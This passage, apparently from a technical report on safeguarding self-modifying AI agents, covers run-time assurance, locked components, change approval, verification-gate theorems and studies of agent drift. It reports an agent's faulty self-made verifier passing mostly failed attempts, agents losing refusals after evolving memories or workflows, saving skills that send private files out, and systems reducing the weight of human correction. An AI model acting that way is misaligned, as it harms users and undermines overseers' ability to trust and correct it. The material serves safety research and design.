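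The switch has to act before the system becomes unsafe. Let *S* be the set of safe states, and let *R* be the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system inside *S*. The complex controller may stay in control only while every state the system could reach before the next check is in *R*.

Suppose a robot cart travels at up to *v* = 2 metres per second, and its simple controller only brakes, at *a* = 4 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/2*a* = 0.5 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the cart can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the switch must hand control to the simple controller when an obstacle is less than 0.7 metres away. At greater distances, the complex controller can steer in any way, even after retraining, and its errors will not cause a collision with a stationary obstacle.

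Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, because a monitor provides the safety evidence while the aircraft is flying. The standards body ASTM has published a practice for using it with functions too complex for ordinary certification. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a related system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls up. This system monitors a pilot's flying instead of a complex controller's.

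Luo and colleagues describe a version for learned controllers, the Neural Simplex Architecture. When the learned controller issues a potentially unsafe command, a baseline controller takes over. The learned controller retrains in the meantime and later regains control. Its developers tried the architecture on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

All these designs depend on assumptions about the sensors, the equipment and the system's reaction time. If worn brakes slow the cart at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs a metre to stop, and a switch that acts at 0.7 metres is too late. The switch and the brake program would both be unchanged, so a lock could not detect the problem. The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. Mars Global Surveyor's fallback mode left a battery in the sun.

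The hospital could have a locked monitor send a trial overdose through the service every minute and move doctors to the emergency order form if the service accepts the overdose. With 2,000 orders a day, one or two real orders might pass between trials. The pharmacy would protect the patients in those cases by refusing unapproved orders, so the monitor works best alongside that separate check.

### Restoring a locked part

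Locked components still get damaged, for example when a disk fails or the power goes out halfway through an update. Repairing this damage doesn't require permission to change the component, because the repair only has to restore the approved content.

NIST's guidelines for firmware are organised around protection, detection and recovery. A device protects its firmware by accepting only authenticated updates or, where the design allows it, updates by someone physically present. It detects damage by checking the firmware before running it. It recovers by obtaining an authentic copy, verifying the signature and overwriting the damaged version. The stored copy should have its own protection, so that an attack on the running firmware can't destroy both.

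Recovery can be completely automatic. It doesn't break the rule that no automatic process may change a locked component, provided that the recovery program can write only approved content. The hospital's program could work as follows if the hash of the dose-limit check no longer matched:

1. Hold new orders for a pharmacist.
2. Save the altered file as evidence.
3. Verify the signature on the stored copy and restore it.
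4. Send one valid order and one overdose through the service.
5. Resume automatic checking if both results are right, or call an engineer if not.

Regenscheid warns that careless recovery can erase the evidence of an attack. It can also restore the weakness that the attacker used, and the device may then cycle through attack and recovery repeatedly. If the hospital's program has to restore the check twice in a day, it should leave orders with the pharmacist and wait for a person to find the cause.

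The recovery program also needs instructions that the damage can't affect. Under the guidelines, a device must not use recovery policies stored among its own settings to repair those settings. It can follow a fixed sequence, such as trying the last working settings, then an earlier saved set, then a remote copy and finally the factory defaults. Factory defaults would be a poor last resort for a list of maximum doses, unless they rejected every order.

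### What formal verification adds

Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the mechanism completely, has always taken the most work to meet. Formal verification meets it with a mathematical proof that covers a program's behaviour on every input it could receive. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification took about 20 person-years, an effort that few locked components could justify.

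AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. That averages nearly 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone will read. A proof checker, which is a much smaller program, confirms each step, so people only need to read the statement that each proof establishes.

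The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, while Claude's proofs cover whether a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could therefore return a wrong answer without violating its proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs apply to 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Even so, the remarkable change in scale weakens the old argument that only tiny components can be verified.

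Claude's proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs as well as the source code that a programmer wrote. Anderson had worried that a compiler, which translates source code into compiled code, could insert a hidden weakness. He wanted developers either to certify the compiler or to check its output independently, and proofs about compiled code provide that independent check.

For the dose-limit check, the hospital would want a proof of this statement for every medicine *m*, weight *w* and dose *d*, where *L*(*m*) is the limit per kilogram:

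the check accepts (*m*, *w*, *d*) if and only if *d* ≤ *L*(*m*) × *w*

The words "if and only if" matter because a check that rejected every order would never accept an overdose, so it would satisfy a statement that covered only acceptance. Weights in pounds or a wrong entry in the list of limits could still lead to a wrong decision, because the proof assumes that the weights and limits are correct.

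Faster proofs may help most when a locked component changes. People would probably leave a known flaw in place or skip the proof if proving the new version correct took them months. If Claude can redo the proof in hours, they can correct the component without lowering the standard of evidence.

### When the locked part is wrong

In September 2019 a security researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the start-up program in Apple's phone chips. A memory error in the program's USB code let someone with a cable run their own software before the signature checks that should have prevented it. The flaw affected models from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Apple could correct it in new chips but not in phones it had already sold, because their start-up program was in read-only memory.

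Permanence also limited the attack, because the attacker couldn't rewrite the start-up program either and the effect ended when the phone restarted. The attack also required physical access. Still, a permanent component should do as little as possible, since a program that only checks a signature has fewer places for an error than one that also handles USB transfers. Manufacturers can put other functions in storage that accepts signed updates.

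Software can become just as hard to correct if nobody checks it again. In one of SEAR's experiments, agents practised robot tasks in simulation without an outside judge, so each had to build its own test of success. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. The program then marked 699 later attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed.

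The cause was the sample of sixteen attempts that the agent used to calibrate the verifier. The three failures in it happened to involve no movement, so a test that looked only for movement would have sorted all sixteen correctly, then accepted later attempts in which the robot moved the object to the wrong place. Three failures are also too few, because a verifier that misses 60% of failures still has a 0.4³ = 6.4% chance of catching all three by luck.

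Two features of the system made the error worse. The robot also used the verifier's verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also recorded the verdict in its notes as fact, and its later sessions relied on it without checking. That run's final score was 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but without that verifier scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Runs with identical set-ups often scored very differently in these experiments, so luck may explain some of the gap.

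This verifier persisted, although nobody had locked it, because nothing in the loop required the agent to retest saved lessons. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on real robots. An agent using Claude Fable 5.1 set itself a maximum reach of 0.49 metres with the gripper held vertically, although tilting the gripper by 15° would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres. The robot failed on two test scenes that lay beyond the limit.

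Locked components can go unchecked in the same way, so the hospital needs to keep testing them with new cases. Each month, pharmacists could write 20 valid orders and 20 orders for overdoses without looking at the existing tests, including some with unusual weights and recently introduced medicines. They should also review cases where a pharmacist disagreed with the check.

Luo and colleagues, whose review discusses the SEAR verifier, add that rollback restores only the software's state. It can't mend a crushed object or a damaged gripper, so before a robot adopts an update, it needs limits on its trials and a way to stop them. Likewise, restoring the correct list of maximum doses doesn't undo orders that the wrong list allowed. The hospital should record which version of the check approved each order, so staff can quickly find the patients who may need help.

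### Who may approve a change

Changing a locked component should start with a report from a doctor, an engineer or the agent itself. People then write the change, and somebody else reviews it. TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021), a guide to signed start-up on PCs, includes an older rule for business systems that whoever can certify a program must not have the right to run it. In the hospital, the account that approves a new dose-limit check should therefore not be able to install it.

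Regenscheid distinguishes authenticity from authorisation. The manufacturer's signature shows that an update is genuine, while the owner gives permission to install it. The hospital needs the same two decisions, because a genuine, signed update to the list of maximum doses may still be wrong for a children's ward.

The number of signatures involves a trade-off. More signatures make it harder for a thief or a careless person to approve a change, but they also make it harder to find enough people at night. Suppose three pharmacists and three engineers each hold a key. Each key has a 1% chance of being in the wrong hands, and each person has a 70% chance of answering a call at night. If these chances are independent, they work out as follows:

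| Signatures required | Chance a thief has enough keys | Chance enough people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| One pharmacist and one engineer | 0.09% | 94.7% |
| Two pharmacists and two engineers | 0.00001% | 61.5% |

Requiring one pharmacist's signature and one engineer's signature is the best choice here. It is much safer than requiring a single signature, and the pharmacist checks the medical limits while the engineer checks the code. The advantage disappears if all six keys are on one server, because a single theft could then take them all.

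The hospital should release the new check in stages. It first tests the check on past orders and artificial overdoses in a test environment. It then runs the old and new checks side by side on live orders and accepts an order only if both do. This protects patients if either version is wrong, but it delays valid orders that the old version rejects by mistake, so a pharmacist has to review those. The new check can work alone after people have explained every disagreement between the two.

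Luo and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each change that includes the exact edit, the model and instructions that produced it, the versions of the data and tests, the results, and the decision. They also recommend rolling back compatible versions together. For example, the hospital might change the dose-limit check to read the new name of the weight field. If the agent later rolled back the update that had renamed the field, the old name would return and the check would fail. The release service should therefore restore only combinations of versions that people have tested.

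An emergency route is necessary because some faults can't wait for every stage. It can be safe if it makes restricting the service easier than loosening its limits. One pharmacist on call could hold orders for a medicine or lower its maximum dose immediately. Raising a limit would still need two signatures and a short set of tests. A second person should review any emergency change the next day, and the system should keep orders on hold until that happens.

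For the most serious changes, the hospital can require someone to be physically present. Regenscheid suggests a dedicated button or a switch on the circuit board, because software can't operate either. A command through a remote console doesn't count, since malware or an agent could send one. But anyone who gets into the server room can use the button or switch. The hospital might require a button press as well as two signatures before replacing its list of accepted keys, which should happen rarely.

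### Approving a range of changes in advance

Some changes to a locked component are predictable enough for people to approve in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through predetermined change control plans. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled medical devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

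The guidance asks for three parts, which the hospital could adapt for the fault that stopped its dose-limit check:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Hospital's plan for a renamed weight field |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Change the field name that the check reads, and nothing else |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with criteria for success | Compare 1,000 patients' weights with last night's copy, require at least 990 to match, then run the locked test orders |
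| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the protocol controls them | A wrong field could allow an overdose, so hold orders until every test passes |

The margin of ten patients allows for those whom nurses have reweighed since last night. A change from kilograms to pounds would alter almost every weight, so it would fail the test. Under this plan, the field name would become a small editable part with its own limits, while the rest of the check stayed locked. The agent could then correct the name in minutes instead of waiting for an engineer.

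The advantage of the FDA's approach is that people review the method of changing a device before there is pressure to restore a service. It works only for changes they can foresee and test. A plan that allowed "any change that improves accuracy" would be too vague to approve specific changes, and the device must also keep its intended use. EU law also allows for changes that a provider documents in advance. The plan itself must be locked, because an agent that could widen the permitted range or weaken the tests could approve its own changes.

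### Patching quickly and patching safely

In mid-November 2026, a series of outages affected US banks, technology companies and government agencies. Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency all had failures in one week. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the banking and NSA outages to botched security patches. AI models had been finding software weaknesses much faster than before, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use similar tools. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to do this work alongside 3,000 of its own staff.

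Some of that month's failures had causes other than patches. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) attributes an air traffic halt in the same period to a newly installed router at a radar facility in Arkansas. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed his company's outage on a "perfect storm" of events and a hidden bug in its infrastructure. But he also said that fear of attacks was pushing Microsoft to release fixes immediately, without the tests it used to run. Companies had often saved such work for weekend nights, when a mistake would affect fewer people, but were now doing it midweek.

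There is a good case for patching despite the outages it can cause. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't always test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a weakness once it is known. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, put more of the blame on how companies use the tools, saying that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Both can be right, since an urgent patch still needs an approver who knows what it might break.

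The hospital can compare the two risks. Let *p*₀ be the chance that an untested patch causes an outage, *p*₁ the chance after a day of tests, and *q* the chance of an attack during that day. If an outage costs *O* and a successful attack costs *B*, waiting is worthwhile when:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *O* > *q* × *B*

Suppose an outage would cost *O*, an attack would cost ten times as much, and tests reduce the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%. The tests then save 0.04 × *O* on average. If attackers can reach the flaw from the internet and the chance of an attack that day is 0.5%, waiting costs an average of 0.005 × 10 × *O* = 0.05 × *O*, so the hospital should patch now. If only computers inside the hospital can reach the flaw and the chance is 0.05%, waiting costs an average of 0.005 × *O*, so the hospital should test first.

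These figures will be guesses, but the hospital can choose something between a full day of tests and none. Trying the patch for an hour on one of the six copies of the service adds only a twenty-fourth of the risk of attack that a full day's delay would, and it will reveal a patch that fails immediately. Engineers can also block access to the vulnerable function while they test. If the function only lets doctors print their orders, the ward can do without it for a day.

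The hospital should be less willing to skip tests for locked components than for others. A bad patch to the application usually causes an outage that staff notice, while a bad patch to the dose-limit check could let overdoses through unnoticed. If attackers might exploit a flaw in the check before a patch has been tested, it is safer to disconnect the check and have pharmacists review orders by hand until testing finishes. That requires enough pharmacists, so the hospital needs to decide in advance whom to call and which orders they will review first.

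## Accepting many self-made changes over time

Even a locked and well-tested acceptance gate makes some mistakes, and an error rate that is tolerable for one change can be far too high for a system that changes itself a thousand times. Small losses can also add up even when the gate applies its rule correctly every time.

### How small errors add up

Suppose 2% of the changes the hospital's agent proposes are harmful, and the gate misses 1% of those. The chance that a proposed change is harmful and gets through is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Over *n* independent proposals, the chance of accepting at least one harmful change is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ.

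| Changes proposed | Chance of accepting at least one harmful change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

Bringing the figure for 1,000 changes down to 1% would require a gate that misses no more than 0.05% of harmful changes. To be 95% confident that the gate was this good, the hospital would have to test it on about 6,000 deliberately harmful changes without a single miss.

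The real risk may be higher, because the errors may not be independent. A gate that has no test for children's doses will miss every harmful change to them. An agent may also resubmit a harmful change in slightly different forms. If it submits 50 forms, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

Drift can build up without any such errors. If a gate with the Infinity Machine's allowance of 0.03 compares each version only with the one before it, ten changes can lower the score from 0.90 to 0.60. Similarly, if each version may cost 1.5 times as much to run as the last, ten changes can raise the cost about 58-fold (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7). Comparing every version with the original, as the hospital already does with its agent's scores on practice faults, prevents both kinds of drift.

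Comparing a new version only with the original can miss later losses. If the score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.78, the system has lost everything it gained but still passes. The hospital can also compare each new version with the best one so far. People also need to update the baseline when the service changes, for example when doctors start prescribing new medicines.

### The verification-limit theorem

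A gate could limit its total risk by becoming stricter with each change. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether it could do so forever and still let the system improve. For the *n*th change, let δₙ be the gate's false acceptance rate and *t*ₙ the share of safe changes that it accepts. Scrivens sets two conditions:

1. Total false acceptance stays finite: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞
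2. Total acceptance of safe changes does not: *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + … = ∞

The first condition rules out any constant false acceptance rate, because even a 1% rate sums to infinity over an endless series of changes. A rate that shrinks like 1/*n*² has a finite sum, which leaves some chance that the system never accepts a harmful change. The second condition rules out a gate that avoids mistakes by rejecting nearly everything.

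The theorem proves that no gate can meet both conditions under four assumptions:

- The gate decides from measurements of each change, such as test results, and harmful changes can produce any measurements that safe ones can.
- The measurements of safe changes keep the same distribution over time, and so do those of harmful changes.
- The two distributions are not too different. Formally, a measure of their difference called the Rényi divergence, of some order above *p*/(*p* − 1), is finite.
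- The false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ, for some constant *c* and some *p* greater than 1.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that a safe change is never more than 99 times as likely as a harmful one to produce a given test result. Then *t*ₙ ≤ 99δₙ, whichever results the gate accepts. Summed over all changes, safe acceptance is at most 99 times false acceptance, so if total false acceptance is finite, total safe acceptance must be too.

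In general, the ratio between the two likelihoods may have no maximum. Scrivens then uses Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, to show that

*t*ₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β, where β = (α − 1)/α

Here α is the order of the Rényi divergence, and *C* depends on how different the distributions are. If δₙ is at most *c*/*n*ᵖ, then *t*ₙ is at most a constant divided by *n*^(*p*β). The sum of these terms is finite when *p*β > 1, which is true whenever α > *p*/(*p* − 1). The third assumption guarantees that such an α exists.

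Scrivens acknowledges a gap in the result. A rate of 1/(*n* ln² *n*) has a finite total but falls too slowly for the proof, and the best possible gate could then meet both conditions. A second theorem covers this case as well by limiting what a gate can achieve over a fixed number of changes *N*. If its false acceptance rates add up to a budget *B*, it does best by spreading the budget evenly, and its total safe acceptance is at most

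*N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ)

This formula assumes that the measurements follow normal distributions. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the distance between the averages for safe and harmful changes, in standard deviations. For Δ = 1 and *B* = 1, the limits are:

| Changes | False acceptance rate for each | Safe changes the best gate accepts | Total safe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
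| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 87.2 |

The hospital faces the same trade-off with its 1,000 changes, of which 980 are safe. With Δ = 1, a gate that misses 1% of harmful changes can accept about 91 of the safe ones. Cutting the miss rate to 0.05% would lower the overall risk from 18% to 1%, but the gate could then accept only about 11 safe changes. With Δ = 5, the stricter gate could still accept about 940. For a realistic number of changes, the quality of the tests therefore matters far more than the theorem.

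### Gates that escape the limit

A gate that accepts only changes proven safe has a false acceptance rate of zero. Scrivens constructs one for a program that steers a robot. Engineers first confirm that the program keeps the robot at least a distance *m* from every obstacle on a fixed list of routes. They then find a number *L* such that changing the program's parameters by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most *L* × *d*. The gate accepts any version whose parameters are less than *r* = *m*/*L* from the original. The robot's path then moves by less than *L* × *r* = *m*, so the robot can't reach an obstacle on those routes.

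Scrivens contrasts this "verification" with the "classification" that the theorem limits, but the new gate also applies a yes-or-no rule to measurements, in this case the parameters. The theorem's limit doesn't apply to the gate because no harmful version lies within the distance *r*, so the assumption that harmful changes can look like any safe one is false within that distance.

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tests both kinds of gate. For a simulated robot with 240 parameters, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, which gives *r* = 0.0073. The verification gate accepted all 500 proposed changes without a mistake and took 0.01 milliseconds for each, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation. However, these changes were about 30 times smaller than those used to test the classifiers, and the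 verification gate accepted no changes of the larger size.

The second condition also counts accepted changes, regardless of how much they improve performance. Inside one safe region, the robot's performance improved by only about 3%. To improve further, the system has to move to the best version it has found, repeat the full safety test there and calculate a new region. Ten such moves raised performance by 10.4%. In one of these runs, the safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 as the program improved. The moves also relied on estimates of *L*, and an underestimate makes the region too large. In a simulated arm task with added obstacles, one run in five wrongly accepted 6 of 400 changes.

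The method depends just as much on the full safety test. Scrivens used it while training a language model with 7.6 billion parameters for 200 steps. When the test used 10 harmful prompts, the model passed all 42 full checks. With 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final model did not pass. The gate can show that a new version is close to one that passed the test, but it can't show that the test covered the right dangers.

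All eighteen classifiers in the companion paper failed the two conditions, including a neural network that had sorted its training examples perfectly. This is weak evidence about the hospital's gate, because the main classifiers tried to judge each program from its parameters without running it. Safe and harmful versions were almost impossible to tell apart this way, with Δ between 0.06 and 0.09 on three robot tasks. Two other methods made no false acceptances when they could run the full simulation, though this took much longer.

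*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies proof to the software that runs AI agents. At each release, a program checks every state of a simplified model of that software for ways around its safety controls. The researchers also give the checker deliberately broken models to confirm that it can detect faults. The central guarantee held through six further releases, one of which added new capabilities. Such a guarantee doesn't weaken as changes accumulate, but it covers only the properties that people wrote down.

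### Which assumptions real systems meet

The assumption that measurements overlap is realistic for most gates that rely on tests, as overfitted patches show. Scrivens argues that overlap is unavoidable, but assumes random changes to continuous parameters, which fits retraining better than edits to code or settings. Measurements of those edits can overlap too, but the hospital would have to check whether they do.

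The distributions are less likely to stay fixed, because an agent may get better at producing harmful changes that pass, and people can improve the tests. If 25 tests each separate safe from harmful changes by one standard deviation, and their errors are independent, together they separate them by √25 = 5 standard deviations. Repeating one test 25 times would help much less, because every repetition would miss the same kinds of harmful changes.

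No system makes infinitely many changes, and Scrivens says that an ordinary classifier may be good enough for about 100 changes with a generous budget. The result also doesn't apply if people limit the possible changes to safe ones in advance, as the hospital does with its tested ranges for server settings. This limit concerns how often a gate makes mistakes, while Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle concern what a checker can decide or prove. This limit gives the hospital a reason to use proof where a property is simple enough, and elsewhere to restrict the number of changes between thorough reviews.

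### What happened when agents changed themselves

The calculations so far assume that harmful changes are rare. Experiments suggest that ordinary self-improvement can weaken an agent's safety quite quickly, even if nobody attacks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after agents changed four parts of themselves: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow.

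Every model tested became less safe after training on problems it had set itself. When the training of one such system, Absolute-Zero, was repeated for 200 steps with a safety test every 10 steps, its safety declined gradually. A short course of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

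The memory test used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through real programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned, while its model stayed the same. For the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that another agent followed, keeping whichever arrangement solved the most coding problems. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write harmful software:

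| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies were two extra instructions, one for the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, and one for the workflow to consider safety when it combined answers. The final workflow, which had looked harmless, produced three answers and chose the best. But it tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

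Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely until about round 60 of 100. It had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and afterwards it offered refunds too freely. The test used only 10 questions every 10 rounds, so the timing is approximate. In a larger set of 40 invented cases, leading models often repeated actions that had earned good ratings, even against the customer's or the company's interests. None did so without the memories. The researchers wrote those memories to reward the wrong action, so the cases show that agents can learn such habits but not how often they would.

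In a test of tool reuse, agents first completed a harmless task, during which they could write a tool, and then a similar task where a carelessly written tool could do damage. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The experiment did not include agents that wrote a new tool for each task, so reuse may not explain all of the unsafe outcomes. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software projects. The best model rejected 7.3% of these projects, and directly instructing it to assess their safety raised that to 69%.

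### Later studies of memory and saved skills

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, repeated the memory experiment with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The agents collected experience only from harmless tasks. Afterwards, every model carried out more harmful requests on all three of the study's benchmarks.

The longer prompts could have caused this by themselves, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web-browsing requests that three of the models carried out:

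| Model | Before | With memories | With equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible for the decline in safety. Zhao and colleagues explain that memories of successful tasks describe how to complete a task, not when to refuse one. Giving an agent more memories at a time made it less safe, and no model regained its original level of safety as the experiment continued. Memories of refusing harmful requests helped, but they also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests.

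Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures, or "skills", for later use. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and various methods of writing skills, giving each a series of malicious and harmless tasks. They then cleared everything except the skills and set three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new tasks. For example, an agent might have learned to send private settings files to an outside address whenever it set up a project.

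Here the harm came mostly from the malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who tested whether agents would obey harmful requests, because Mao and colleagues tested whether agents would cause harm that nobody had asked for. In two combinations they studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16% to 35%, and six more raised it only to 41%. A monthly average of the agent's behaviour could therefore miss the few tasks that caused most of the increase in harm.

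Their remedy, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent reuses it. For one agent, it reduced harm in the new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of those tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version kept completion at 52.0% and allowed 5.3% harm. A third version, which had the same controls but judged skills only by their usefulness, reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing poor skills of any kind.

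*MemEvoBench* (2026), which tested nine models, also found that correcting the memory worked better than adding safety instructions. These studies are newer than the original, but they do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. The effect goes in the same direction across models from several companies, but its size varies greatly.

The hospital had decided to let its agent freely edit the agent's notes on past faults, as long as the hospital kept measuring the agent's capability. That now looks too lenient, because an agent's notes can make it more useful and less safe at the same time.

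### Measuring drift from the original

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect this kind of change while it was happening. They gave Qwen3-8B 189 tasks, divided equally between writing code, answering questions that invite common misconceptions, and solving school mathematics problems. The model revised each answer for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the system calculated a Goal Drift Index by comparing the new answer with the first one:

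index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures how far that aspect has moved from the original. "Distribution" covers changes across a series of answers, and "structure" covers features such as length and layout. The researchers set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using a small set of examples that people had judged. A task stopped when the index passed the threshold, the answer broke all its constraints, the risk of losing earlier gains became too high, quality changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles, or the cycles ran out.

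| Task | First score | Final score | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Truthfulness improved least and accounted for all the violations, more than half of which were invented facts. Code and mathematics probably benefited from having constraints that a program can check exactly.

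The model's parameters never changed, so the study covers repeated revision of answers, not lasting changes to a system. It also had no comparison group without the safeguards. The system guided each revision by scoring answers against known solutions, which a live service usually doesn't have. Sahoo and colleagues also give two conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled on an answer before the cycles ran out. The study is more useful as a design for a monitor than as proof that the monitor works.

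The index has a more basic limitation, because it measures how much an answer has changed, not whether the change is harmful. Correcting a wrong answer may greatly alter its meaning. Changing "give up to 300 mg" to "give up to 3,000 mg" leaves the layout and most of the words the same but could kill a child. The hospital can use such an index to decide which changes people should read, as long as exact tests still block overdoses.

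### Usefulness and learnability

Even if monitoring detects a problem, people have to be able to correct it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that changes which make a system more useful can also make it harder to correct. They call the ability to learn from later correction "teachability", and say that a safe self-modifying system needs both teachability and good current behaviour.

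The argument builds on a theoretical result from 2025. A limited number of examples can reliably teach a system a general rule only if the range of models it could become is also limited. If self-made changes keep widening that range, the system may learn each correction as a special case. For example, an engineer might correct the hospital's agent on 20 faults involving paracetamol orders. The agent could then handle those 20 properly and still make the same mistake with ibuprofen.

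A system can also become less sensitive to correction. Suppose it learns from both task scores and human feedback and can change how much weight each gets. If feedback sometimes lowers its score, the system will tend to keep changes that reduce the weight of feedback. It would still run every update people gave it, but each would have less effect. This system wouldn't need to resist anybody, unlike the realistic agent that protects its goals.

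Wang and colleagues present a small experiment on an artificial classification task, only as an illustration of the idea. One learner stopped training at a fixed limit, while another went on to 2.4 times that amount. They reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. After the same short course of correction, accuracy on new examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is very weak evidence that the effect matters in practice because it is much smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than 0.3 points for each learner.

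Making a system as teachable as possible also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues accept that keeping spare capacity for future corrections may reduce performance. A system that learns easily may also learn from the wrong people. Mao and colleagues' agents, for example, learned from three malicious tasks. The hospital should therefore accept lasting corrections only from authorised staff.

Wang and colleagues propose that a gate accept a change only if the system remains useful enough and teachable enough. To measure teachability, the hospital's engineers could copy the agent each month, teach the copy a new rule from 20 examples, test it on 50 new cases and then delete the copy. If the original agent went from 60% to 90% on such a test and the present one reaches only 70%, the agent has become harder to correct. The test is useful even if the language model is locked, because a large store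 of old notes can outweigh a new instruction.

### A monitoring procedure

The hospital can combine these checks into a procedure that runs alongside the gate:

1. Save a complete copy of the original agent, including its notes, tools and instructions, and record its scores on every test. Only people may replace this baseline.
2. After every ten lasting changes, and at least once a month, test the whole agent against the baseline.
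3. After 50 lasting changes, block any more until people have reviewed them.
4. If the agent fails a full test, stop its self-made changes and restore the last version that passed.

A lasting change is anything that could affect the agent's later behaviour, such as a new note or tool. Restarts and changes to settings within tested ranges don't count, although the full tests will cover the combined effect of the settings changes. An agent that writes one note after each of 40 repairs a month will need a full test about once a week and a review about every five weeks.

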